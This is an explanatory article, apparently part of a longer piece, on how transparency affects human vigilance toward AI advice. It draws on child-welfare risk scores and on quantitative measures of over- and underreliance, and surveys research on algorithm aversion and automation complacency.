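# Four kinds of transparency in human-AI teams and their effect on vigilance

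## What are the four kinds of transparency, and what is vigilance?

In a human-AI team, one or more people work with an AI system on a shared task and are free to accept, change or reject what the AI does. Examples include doctors who read scans with the help of software and judges who see a computed risk of reoffending before they set bail. These teams go wrong when people reject advice they should take or accept advice they shouldn't. Transparency, in the broad sense used here, is any information or arrangement that lets a user see when to rely on the AI. The most familiar of its four kinds is explanation, which is information about why the AI gave a particular output or how it reaches outputs in general. Performance metrics show how often the AI has been right. Dynamic allocation divides the work between person and AI case by case. Confidence information is the AI's own estimate of how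 likely one output is to be right.

### A caseworker and a score

Child protection offices in the United States show both kinds of failure. Social workers have a few minutes to decide which families to investigate, based on a caller's account and the family's past record (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together*). In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its hotline workers a statistical tool to help with this decision. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the tool's two models, which estimate, for each child in a report, the chance that the authorities will place the child outside the home and the chance that someone will report the child again. The software converts each estimate to a whole number from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest one across both models and all the children. If any child's placement score reaches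 18, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

For a time, a fault made some of the tool's database queries return zeros, and some families got a score that did not match their records. Most of the errors were small, but suppose a large one gives a 6 to a family whose records warrant a 19. The caller was vague and other reports are waiting, so the caseworker accepts an output she should have rejected and closes the file. The next family also warrants a 19, and the tool correctly shows 19. The caseworker thinks the score reflects old problems, so she rejects an output she should have accepted and persuades her supervisor to let her close that file too.

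Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, made a decision similar to the second one. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 caseworker meetings there for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* Some of the caseworkers had access to a similar 20-point risk score. One team closed a report of suspected neglect with a score of 19. A caseworker reasoned that the boy was not malnourished, had soap to wash with, and had eventually got home from school.

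It is harder than it looks to tell whether that team erred, because a risk score is wrong when it misstates the risk, and one child's later history cannot show whether it did. In Douglas County, a child with the top score of 20 had a 35 percent chance of removal from the home within two years, and a child who scored below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance. Nearly two thirds of the children with the top score would therefore stay at home during that time, even if the scores were accurate. The Allegheny fault was useful to researchers because De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate what the score should have been and compare it with the one on the worker's screen.

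### Trust, reliance and how they fail

Reliance is whether a user accepts or rejects AI output. Trust is an attitude, so a user can trust the output without relying on it. For example, a caseworker may believe a high score and still close the report because a colleague visited the family last week. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn against equating trust with adherence in this setting, since the tool measures only one of the factors that bear on an investigation. Reliance is calibrated, or appropriate, when the user accepts correct output and rejects incorrect output. Overreliance means accepting incorrect output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output.

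Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people often chose a human forecast over a statistical one that predicted better, and named this algorithm aversion. People were especially likely to do this after watching the algorithm perform, even when they had seen it outperform the human. The term now covers any tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of worse human judgement. The caseworker might show it by ignoring every score since the day she heard about the fault.

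The opposite tendency has two names, automation complacency and automation bias, which the philosopher John Zerilli distinguished in his slides for a conference talk, *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* (2019). In automation complacency, operators start to assume that the system is infallible and stop monitoring it, so they detect fewer of its failures. For example, a caseworker might no longer open the family's file. In automation bias, operators trust the system so much that they ignore other sources of information, including their own senses. A caseworker might read in the file about a fresh injury and still go with the 6 on the screen. The two can be hard to separate. De-Arteaga and colleagues use "automation bias" both for acting on a wrong recommendation and for missing a problem because the system raised no flag, and the latter is hard to tell from complacency.

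### From the control room to algorithmic vigilance

Engineers and psychologists worried about overtrust long before machine learning. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", about people who monitor automated plants. She observed that designers bring in a computer because it can decide faster and consider more factors than a person can, and then ask a person to check its decisions, which nobody can do in real time. She also drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, in the older sense of sustained watching, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators who only watch also lose the skills they would need to take over.

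Zerilli and several colleagues applied this worry to machine learning in 2019, calling it "the control problem". They argued that experts become complacent as readily as novices and that training does little to prevent it. They thought the problem was worst with systems that work well most of the time, because people stay alert when a tool is plainly unreliable and are hardly needed when it is nearly perfect. Their preferred remedy was to break a decision into parts, give the machine only the parts it handles better than people, and leave the human with absorbing work. The human and the machine would pass work back and forth where both are competent.

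Three years later, a research review by Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022), *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, placed aversion and complacency on one spectrum. It runs from opposition (extreme aversion or distrust) to loafing (extreme complacency or bias), with algorithmic vigilance as the ideal midpoint. "Loafing" comes from social psychology, where "social loafing" means making minimal effort as a member of a group. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in human-AI teams* describes algorithmic loafing as mindlessly following recommendations out of reluctance to engage with them analytically.

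Vigilance in this newer sense means staying engaged enough to use good AI output and catch bad output, not just watching. The Allegheny workers showed at least some of this vigilance. They were less likely to follow the tool when the score on the screen was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

How often people agree with the AI is a poor guide to how vigilant they are. In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate, and they identified only two decisions that a high score had changed. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in another county, where workers did not follow the score mechanically either. Children with high scores were investigated no more often than they would have been without the tool. Yet injury-related hospital admissions fell by 21 percent among children whose teams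 could see the score, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. The teams' notes suggest that the score led them to focus on matters it left out, such as family structure and recent changes at home. The Douglas County transcripts record what people said and decided, but not what happened to the children afterwards, so we cannot tell from them whether those workers were vigilant or just unaffected by the score.

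### What the caseworker sees or does

One kind of transparency is an explanation, either of a single score or of the tool in general. The Douglas County screen showed the score on a dial, with a graph of predicted removal rates along the scale, but gave no reasons for the score. The workers guessed that the tool was especially sensitive to parental drinking, allegations of sexual abuse and abuse of young children. They also expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. An explanation of one score would list the factors that raised it most, such as two earlier reports and a previous placement in care. An explanation of the tool in general would make clear that it uses past records and takes no account of the call that has just come in. The workers had heard this in a three-hour training session, though some admitted that they had not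 read the materials.

Performance metrics show the tool's track record rather than how it works. The caseworker would see how many of the children who scored 18 or more two years ago were later removed by the county, and perhaps the same figure for babies or for families with no earlier file. The 2022 review favours continuous feedback over a single cumulative figure, so that users know how the system currently compares with them. This is difficult in child protection because the Douglas County tool forecasts removal within 24 months, so the full results for this month's scores won't be available for two years.

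Under dynamic allocation, the software might close the reports with the lowest scores and send the caseworker the rest, or she might choose for each report whether to decide alone or see a score. The first arrangement is hypothetical in this field, because Grimon and Mills found that law and practice ruled out testing decisions made by the algorithm alone.

Dividing up work can count as transparency, though not obviously, because it can inform the people involved. According to the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a system should make visible not only explanations but also its confidence, its history of reliability and, for teams, the current distribution of functions and each teammate's tasks. On this view, a hand-over carries information. When a caseworker receives a report, she can infer that the software should not settle that case. She can infer this only if she knows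 the rule for sorting reports, so an office that used a hidden threshold would divide the work without informing her.

The review also stretches the category to include user control over the output. Its abstract refers to dynamic task allocation, but part of its evidence is that people who can modify an algorithm's forecasts keep taking it seriously after they have seen it make mistakes. That finding matches *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, in which the size of the permitted change made little difference. For the caseworker, this control would be a box in which she could change a 15 to a 14 before the score goes on file. Deciding who handles which report is a different arrangement, and the two can conflict. Under the strict division of labour that Zerilli and his colleagues recommended in 2019, people would not adjust the machine's share of the work, because human adjustments tend to introduce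 errors. Evidence that people like to adjust a score is therefore weak evidence that splitting the caseload would keep them alert.

Confidence information is about the current case, whereas a performance metric summarizes past cases. A risk score already represents a probability. If it is restated as the forecast "the county will not remove this child within two years", the Douglas County figures put confidence in that forecast above 95 percent for a child who scores below 9 and at about 65 percent for a child who scores 20. Such numbers are useful only if the AI's confidence is calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80 percent of the outputs it gives with 80 percent confidence turn out to be right.

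Calibrated confidence in an AI does not guarantee calibrated reliance by its users. The Douglas County workers were shown the predicted removal rates, but in the transcripts they discussed only the score. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant.

### Three claims to test

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that dynamic task allocation, confidence information and performance metrics "may ultimately prove more useful" than explanations, and may do far more to keep people vigilant. One reason they give is that explanations can backfire. Too much detail can overload people so that they accept a model's mistakes, and a confusing explanation can put them off a good model. Other researchers can dispute this conclusion, and Zerilli and colleagues hedge it with "may" because their review leaves questions open, including how the forms of transparency compare at rebuilding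 trust after a user has seen the AI fail.

Aversion and its opposite, which the review calls appreciation, both harm the team, but the authors expect measures against aversion to matter more in the longer term. This is a shift from the 2019 work, which dealt mostly with complacency, though one of that work's premises supports it. If complacency stops being dangerous once a system is nearly perfect, then as systems improve, a caseworker loses less by accepting scores without checking them and more by ignoring them.

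The review also aims to "draw attention to the ecological validity of results in this field", meaning whether experimental findings hold in ordinary work, and it cautions that many laboratory results may not. A volunteer who judges invented families for an hour has no backlog of reports and no supervisor to persuade, and no child is harmed by a wrong judgment.

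## Is vigilance really halfway between distrust and overtrust?

The 2022 review puts vigilance at the midpoint of a line from opposition to loafing. If a person's position on that line is the share of AI output she accepts, simple arithmetic can test the claim.

### Four users and one formula

Suppose someone has to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, and an AI labels each review before she decides. Let p be the share of the AI's labels that are right. Let H, her correct acceptance rate, be the share of right labels that she accepts. Let F, her wrong acceptance rate, be the share of wrong labels that she accepts. She can reach the right answer by accepting a right label, which happens in pH of all cases, or by rejecting a wrong one, which happens in (1−p)(1−F) of them. Because there are only two labels, rejecting the wrong one always leaves the right one. Her results, which are also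 the team's, are therefore:

team accuracy = pH + (1−p)(1−F)

Here is how four users would do with an AI that is right 80 percent of the time and with one that is right 98 percent of the time.

| User | H | F | Labels accepted (p = 0.8) | Team accuracy (p = 0.8) | Team accuracy (p = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 100% | 80% | 98% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 20% | 2% |
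| Accepts a random half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Checks the labels | 0.9 | 0.3 | 78% | 86% | 89.6% |

A user who accepts or rejects each label by tossing a coin lands in the exact middle of the acceptance scale, and half her answers are wrong. A user who checks the labels does much better. If the AI labels 80 of 100 reviews correctly, she accepts 72 of the 80 right labels and rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones, so 86 of her answers are right. She also accepts the other 6 wrong labels, for a total of 78, which puts her closer to full acceptance than to the middle.

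Her acceptance rate doesn't explain her score, though. Someone who accepted 78 labels at random would get only about 67 reviews right. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) derives the range of scores that a given acceptance rate allows. With this AI and 78 acceptances, the range runs from 58 right answers, if all 22 rejections are mistakes, to 98, if the rejections include all 20 of the AI's wrong labels.

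On a square plot with F along the bottom and H up the side, total distrust is the bottom left corner, total acceptance is the top right corner, and the coin-tosser is halfway along the diagonal between them. Everyone on that diagonal accepts right and wrong labels at the same rate. The checker is well above the diagonal, near the top left corner, which represents a perfect user who accepts every right label and no wrong ones.

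Schoeffer and colleagues also show that the best acceptance rate equals the AI's accuracy, since a perfect user accepts exactly the labels that are right. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, that means accepting 80 labels in 100. A user who accepts only 50 can't score above 70, because at least 30 of the labels she rejects are right. To beat the AI, she has to accept more than 2p − 1 of its labels, where p is its accuracy. That threshold is 60 percent here and would be 80 percent if the AI were right 90 percent of the time. There is no such cut-off for accepting too many labels. A user who accepts 95 can still beat the AI if most of the five she rejects are wrong, although accepting that many limits how much better she can do.

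In some situations the best choice is at one extreme, either always following the AI or never following it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which a person may learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern. If all the errors are random, people should always follow an AI that is better than they are on average and never follow one that is worse. Checking is useful only when wrong outputs contain some recognisable sign of the error.

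### When checking beats full acceptance

A user who accepts everything scores p, so the checker improves on that when

pH + (1−p)(1−F) > p

Moving pH to the right-hand side gives (1−p)(1−F) > p(1−H). In words, the wrong labels she rejects have to outnumber the right labels she rejects. Dividing both sides by (1−p)(1−H) turns this into the break-even condition:

(1−F)/(1−H) > p/(1−p)

The left side is how many times more likely the checker is to reject a wrong label than a right one. The right side is the odds that a label is right. She rejects 70 percent of wrong labels and 10 percent of right ones, so her ratio is 7. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. Her ratio is higher than that, so her checking does more good than harm.

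When the AI is right 98 percent of the time, the odds that a label is right are 49 to 1, well above her ratio of 7 to 1. In 1,000 reviews she would reject 14 of the 20 wrong labels, but also 98 of the 980 right ones. Her accuracy would be 89.6 percent, compared with 98 percent for the AI alone. For someone with her ratio, rejecting labels lowers accuracy once the AI is right more than 87.5 percent of the time. The next section discusses what this means as AI systems improve.

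This example holds H and F fixed while the AI gets better, but real users may not behave that way. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people quickly came to over-rely on highly reliable automation and under-relied on poor automation. A user who notices that the AI is nearly always right may therefore reject correct labels less often.

The condition also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong output is k times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the odds on the right-hand side are divided by k. With the 98 percent AI, the checker's work is worthwhile once k is greater than 7. A ratio that high is quite plausible for a missed tumour, but much less so for a fake hotel review.

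A 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how the condition can fail. Schoeffer and colleagues reconstructed the participants' behaviour from the published averages. In one group, participants accepted about 86 percent of the outputs of an AI that was right about 67 percent of the time. They rejected correct outputs in 10 percent of all cases and wrong ones in only about 4 percent, so they were right 61.5 percent of the time, less often than the AI alone. Judged by their acceptance rate, they relied on the AI too much. But moving them towards the middle by having them reject more outputs with the same judgement would have made their results worse, because most of their rejections were mistakes.

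### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, has separate measures for the two things that the acceptance rate mixes up. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell right output from wrong. Bias, written c, is the general tendency to accept or reject, whatever the quality of the output. The standard formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

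c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A negative c means a lean towards acceptance, and a positive c means a lean towards rejection.

The coin-tosser has a sensitivity of 0 and a bias of 0. The checker has a sensitivity of about 1.8 and a bias of about −0.4, so she leans towards acceptance, though arguably not far enough. For a given sensitivity d′, the most accurate bias is ln[(1−p)/p]/d′, where p is the share of the AI's labels that are correct. At that bias, she would accept about 85 percent of the 80 percent AI's labels and be right 87 percent of the time. With the 98 percent AI, she would accept about 99.7 percent and be right 98.1 percent of the time, a tenth of a point better than the AI alone. Anyone who looked only at her acceptance rate would think she wasn't checking.

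The midpoint is right in one special case. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, modelled what people do when their own first answer differs from the AI's, and found that a neutral bias is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. When two equally good judges disagree on a two-option question, each is right half the time. If instead the AI is right 80 percent of the time and the person 60 percent, and their errors are independent, the AI is right in about 73 percent of their disagreements, so the person should favour the AI's answer.

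People don't seem to make this adjustment well. Berger and colleagues pooled 41,809 choices by 1,229 people from ten datasets, which covered skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, rearrest predictions and several kinds of online text. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80 percent of the time if it was wrong. Given the first figure, the second is weak evidence of vigilance, since people who hardly ever change their minds will reject most bad advice along with most good advice.

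The break-even condition applies to these disagreements too. Of every 100 cases, about 21 were disagreements in which the AI was right and about 13 were disagreements in which it was wrong, so the odds in its favour were roughly 1.6 to 1. People were only about 1.2 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. On those averages, someone who always accepted the AI's advice would have settled about 62 percent of the disagreements correctly, compared with about 52 percent for the participants.

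The averages combine datasets with two different problems. In the hotel-review dataset, the AI was right 87 percent of the time and unaided people 51 percent, barely better than guessing, so people could have gained a lot by accepting more of its advice. In a book-review dataset, where people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, they were right 88 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. Their bias was already close to neutral, so they had little to gain from accepting more or less advice and needed to get better at spotting which advice was wrong. Berger and colleagues also found no systematic difference in how strong and weak performers used advice, although the weak ones had more reason to accept it.

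### Did the user rely on the AI at all?

H and F also have a weakness, which is that they don't show whether the AI influenced a person's answers. Someone who never looks at the AI's labels might get 90 percent of the reviews right where the AI is right, and 70 percent right where the AI is wrong. Her answers would match 90 percent of the right labels and 30 percent of the wrong ones, so her H would be 0.9, her F 0.3 and her score 86 percent, exactly the same as the checker's.

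Schemmer and colleagues point out this problem with measuring reliance by agreement, and solve it by asking people for an answer before they see the advice. They then drop all the cases in which the person's first answer matched the AI's. Two measures come from the rest:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, among those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
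- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she keeps her own answer, among those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

The person who never looks at the labels scores 0 on relative AI reliance and 100 percent on relative self-reliance. Suppose the checker starts with the right answer on 48 of the 80 reviews that the AI labels correctly and on 16 of the 20 that it labels wrongly, so she gets 64 right alone. After seeing the labels, she switches to the AI's answer on 24 of the 32 reviews where she was wrong and the AI was right, and on 2 of the 16 where she was right and the AI was wrong. Her relative AI reliance is 75 percent and her relative self-reliance is 87.5 percent. She finishes with 86 percent correct, which counts as complementary performance because it beats both her own 64 percent and the AI's 80 percent.

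Researchers need to measure both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because a change that raises one can lower the other, and the increase alone would look like an improvement. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that listed the features behind an output, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation at all.

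A combined score can hide the same thing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without (40.0 percent). The gain seems to have come from a shift in bias toward accepting advice, which raises appropriate reliance when most of the advice is right.

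However, people asked for a first answer may anchor on it, which would make them look more stubborn than they are in ordinary use. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an image-classification experiment in which people who answered first accepted less of the AI's output and were less accurate than people who saw its answer straight away. Many jobs also don't require a first answer. A hotline worker in Allegheny County doesn't record a formal verdict before she sees the score, so nobody could calculate her relative self-reliance from the county's records.

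### What studies measure now

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures for appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) screened 729 search results and found 22 experiments that measured it through behaviour. Ten counted cases of overreliance and underreliance, which the review calls the traditional view. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two measured whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed the final decision.

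These views can classify the same event differently. Suppose a user judges a fake review to be genuine, the AI gives the same answer, and she keeps hers. On the traditional view she has over-relied, because she accepted a wrong output. Schemmer and colleagues exclude this case, because the AI only confirmed what she already thought. Schoeffer and colleagues instead define over-reliance as accepting the AI's outputs at a rate higher than its accuracy. By that standard, a person who accepts 80 percent of the outputs of an AI that is 80 percent accurate neither over-relies nor under-relies, even if she accepts all the wrong outputs and rejects a quarter of the right ones.

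Of the 22 studies, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, the most common measure. Thirteen measured overreliance but only eight measured underreliance, which is odd given that Berger and colleagues found people more prone to rejecting good advice. Eight studies reported how often users agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither measure depends on whether the AI was right, so neither could distinguish the checker from someone who accepts 78 labels at random.

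In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Lee (2026) proposes a simpler measure of discrimination, the "reliance slope", which is H − F. It is 0.6 for the checker and 0 for the other three users in the table. The slope is easy to explain to a manager, but it doesn't show whether checking is worthwhile. The checker's slope is also 0.6 with the 98 percent AI, where her checking does more harm than good.

Vigilance also has to be sustained, which none of these rates measure. A person who checks carefully for an hour and then stops can have the same average H and F as someone who checks moderately well all day. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow reliance over time. Lee suggests comparing people's behaviour before and after the AI makes a mistake, and recording how long they take to confirm or override its output. Response time is only a rough sign of effort, since a slow user may be distracted,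 but it can give reason to doubt that someone who approves every output in half a second is checking carefully.

In an experiment with only a handful of questions, a team may also outperform its AI by luck, without being vigilant. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI that is right on seven questions out of ten and a user who accepts seven of its answers at random. She beats the AI about 18 percent of the time, even though she cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

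### Why not just ask people whether they trust it?

Trust questionnaires are easy to run, and 20 of the 22 studies collected some kind of subjective rating alongside the behaviour. These ratings are only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-rated reliance on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation.

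Reported trust can differ from behavior for ordinary reasons. Lee notes that people may report low trust in an AI but still follow it because they are short of time or their employer expects them to, or report high trust but ignore it in the cases that matter most.

A better questionnaire wouldn't fix this. Even if trust ratings predicted acceptance perfectly, the researcher would learn only how often each person accepts the AI's outputs, and that rate is the same for the checker and the random accepter. To find out who is vigilant, the researcher also has to know which outputs were right.

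### Three other ideas of vigilance

The psychologist Neville Moray, who studied how operators monitor automated systems, offered a different standard in the early 2000s. He argued that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often she should check the system. An operator who checks less often than the best rate is complacent, one who checks more often is sceptical, and one who checks at the best rate is "eutactic". Even a eutactic operator will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency.

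Moray's scale also has a good state between two bad ones, but it measures how often a person checks the AI's outputs instead of how often she accepts them, and the best rate of checking depends on the situation. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check an output properly, and a check exposes 70 percent of errors. If the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, a person finds an error for about every 70 minutes of checking. If it is wrong 2 percent of the time, she needs about 12 hours. Whether 12 hours is too long depends on how much harm the error would have done and what else she could have done with the time. The best rate could be close to checking every output or close to checking none, and there is no reason to expect it to be halfway between.

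Another account comes from the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and several colleagues, who in 2010 described "epistemic vigilance", the mental processes with which people monitor whether a speaker is reliable and whether a message is believable. On this account, vigilance and trust don't compete, and a person can trust a source while monitoring it. A caseworker may trust her colleague completely and still notice when his report of a home visit doesn't fit the file, and her vigilance is part of what makes it sensible to trust him. If this is right, vigilance has no natural place on a line from distrust to trust, because it can go with a good deal of trust.

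Ding, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Risk Reduction*, looked for this combination, which they called "vigilant trust", in a national survey in China. Interviewers collected 10,294 valid responses between October 2024 and February 2025. The main analysis covered 6,617 people, leaving out those who answered "do not know" to key questions. The survey measured people's general readiness to trust automated technology separately from their beliefs that such technology is competent, well-meaning or principled. People who were readier to trust in general saw more benefits in AI and also slightly more risks, while those who believed the technology was well-meaning saw fewer risks. People who saw more risks were, if anything, a little more willing to accept AI.

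This is weak evidence about vigilance. The correlation between general readiness to trust and perceived risk was only 0.04. The researchers inferred vigilant trust from the pattern of answers rather than measuring it, and a survey at one point in time can't show what caused what. "Acceptance" meant finding applications such as household robots and self-driving cars acceptable, and respondents never had to accept or reject an AI's output. About 88 percent of them had never heard of generative AI.

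More importantly, someone who knows that a technology is risky may do nothing about it. Ding and colleagues suggest that people who believe the government has AI under control may become less vigilant while remaining aware of the risks. So the survey supports the idea that trust and concern can occur in the same person, but we would need evidence on H and F to show that people who trust an AI can also be good at catching its errors.

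*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* offers a hint in the other direction. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying less on the AI, while those who used the AI's explanations tended to report relying on it more. The relationships were small, and they don't show whether people used the evidence because they doubted the AI or came to doubt it after using the evidence. Still, using the evidence is close to what most people would mean by vigilance, and here it was associated with less confidence in the AI.

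### An attitude instead of an acceptance rate

A defender of the midpoint can reasonably reply to this arithmetic that the spectrum describes attitudes rather than acceptance rates. Someone who has decided that the AI is useless, or that it is infallible, has no reason to examine any particular output. Someone who thinks it is often right but might be wrong this time does have a reason. How much she accepts after looking depends on the AI, so she may accept 78 percent of one system's output and 99.7 percent of another's without any change in attitude.

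I think this keeps most of what is useful in the idea. It explains why opposition and loafing belong in the same theory even though they lead to opposite behaviour. A person who rejects every output and a person who accepts every output are in opposite corners of the square of H and F, but both are on the diagonal because their decisions don't depend on the quality of the output.

A moderate attitude isn't enough for vigilance, though. The coin-tosser may have balanced views about the AI but no time to read the reviews, or no idea what a fake one looks like. A moderate attitude may not be necessary either. Someone who distrusts the software and checks every file hoping to find mistakes could have the highest sensitivity in her office, as long as she accepts the outputs that pass her checks.

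If vigilance is a midpoint between attitudes, people with moderate trust should be better at telling right outputs from wrong ones than people with very low or very high trust. A researcher could test this by collecting a trust rating for each person, along with how often they accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones, and checking whether the ability to tell them apart peaks between the extremes of trust. The 0.425 correlation between self-rated reliance and following advice can't settle this, because it concerns how much advice people accept rather than how well they choose which advice to accept.

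## What pushes people towards distrust or overtrust?

Distrust often starts when a user sees the AI make a mistake, while overtrust tends to grow over long periods in which the user sees no mistakes.

### Losing faith after a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with 2,367 participants in all. In one, people played a business school admissions officer. They read eight facts about a real former applicant, such as a test score and the quality of an interview, and forecast the student's later success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecast from the same facts.

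The researchers randomly divided 361 people into four groups. Before the main task, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw their errors, another saw the model's forecasts and errors, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

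The model's forecasts correlated more strongly with the students' results than people's forecasts did (0.53 compared with 0.16), and betting on the model would have earned an average of $1.78 instead of $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five experiments, the model had the smaller average error for 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, but as a group those 741 were still among the least likely to choose it.

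The same thing happened when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In the smaller of the two airline experiments, the difference could have been due to chance when the analysis excluded people who had not seen the model perform better, but a repeat with 1,036 people found a clear effect.

The pay figures also show how often people saw the model miss. Earning $1.78 out of a possible $10 means that the model came within five percentiles less than a fifth of the time, so someone who watched it for 15 rounds saw it miss about 12 times. Her own forecasts would have missed about 13 times. But watching the model lowered people's confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while watching a human forecaster lowered confidence in the human in only one.

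Inflated expectations may explain part of the disappointment. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected a person to get 17, but people got about 2. Participants also thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this could see her own bad forecast as a temporary lapse and the model's as a permanent flaw.

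The effect is easy to overstate. Among people in that experiment who thought the model would make perfect forecasts more often than they would, 63 percent bet on it if they hadn't seen it perform, and 55 percent still did after watching it err.

### When people prefer the algorithm

In the control groups of these experiments, people chose the algorithm more often than the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) pointed this out in *Algorithm appreciation* because other researchers were citing the experiments as proof that people generally dislike algorithms.

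In one of their own experiments, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. Some people read that an algorithm had produced it, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Logg and colleagues then calculated the weight each person put on the advice:

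weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Scores run from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it. The average was 0.45 when the advice came from the algorithm and 0.30 when it came from other people. At those rates, someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice, but only to 149 on the same advice from people.

Even the group that believed in the algorithm gave the advice too little weight. People who get advice from one randomly chosen person usually do best by giving it a weight of about 0.5. The advice here was the average of 415 people's guesses, so it deserved more weight than that. The participants preferred algorithmic advice to human advice but underused both.

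Logg and colleagues found the same preference for algorithmic advice in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. It weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among national security professionals, who made less accurate forecasts because they discounted the algorithm's advice.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the experiments made different comparisons. A person may prefer an algorithm's judgment to a stranger's but her own to the algorithm's, and then think less of the algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Participants in the weight-guessing task did not see the algorithm's mistakes.

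### How common is each reaction?

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people and found a mild aversion to AI, with an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. If we picked at random one person who responded to an AI and one who responded to a human, the human would get the more favourable response about 56 times in 100.

This analysis compares how consumers respond to AI and to humans, including what they feel and believe. Only 67 of the 440 results measure behaviour, and 275 of the 440 lack information on whether the AI performed better or worse than the human. Preferring a human is a mistake only if the human performs worse, so we can't use the −0.21 to work out how often people reject good advice.

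Aversion also varied a lot around this average. It was strong when the AI was inferior (−0.53) and too small to distinguish from zero when it was superior (−0.11). People favoured a human expert over AI but were indifferent between AI and a non-expert, which fits the weight-guessing result. Aversion shrank from −0.42 in studies published between 2015 and 2019 to −0.12 in those published from 2020. The newest of these studies date from 2023, so we can learn little from them about people who have used chatbots for years. *From Tools to Agents*, a separate meta-analysis of 287 results, also found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI.

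*AI aversion or appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025) is another attempt to reconcile the findings. Across 442 results, people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and that the task didn't call for treating someone as an individual (an effect of 0.27). Otherwise, they preferred humans (−0.50). According to MIT Sloan, people tend to favour AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales or dating a painting.

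So mild aversion is the more common reaction in these comparisons, though it has been fading and it reverses for some tasks. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right on 75 percent of trials. Participants overrode right advice on 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7 percent, so about two thirds of their overrides were mistakes. They would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had accepted all the advice, but with these overrides they could have reached 64 percent at best.

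### Why people stop checking a reliable system

The main irony in Bainbridge's 1983 paper is that a more advanced control system can make the human operator more important, because the operator has to deal with whatever the system can't. The same system leaves the operator with little to do the rest of the time.

Zerilli and his colleagues, in their 2019 work on the control problem, divided the resulting trouble into four difficulties:

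- **Capacity.** People can't follow what the machine is doing. In high-frequency trading, software can make many more trades while someone is still diagnosing a fault, and some of those trades may exploit it.
- **Attention.** Besides losing focus on an uneventful display, people struggle when they suddenly have to act. A driver whose car has been steering itself may have to go from almost no workload to a heavy one within seconds.
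- **Attitude.** The operator grows complacent as the system keeps working.
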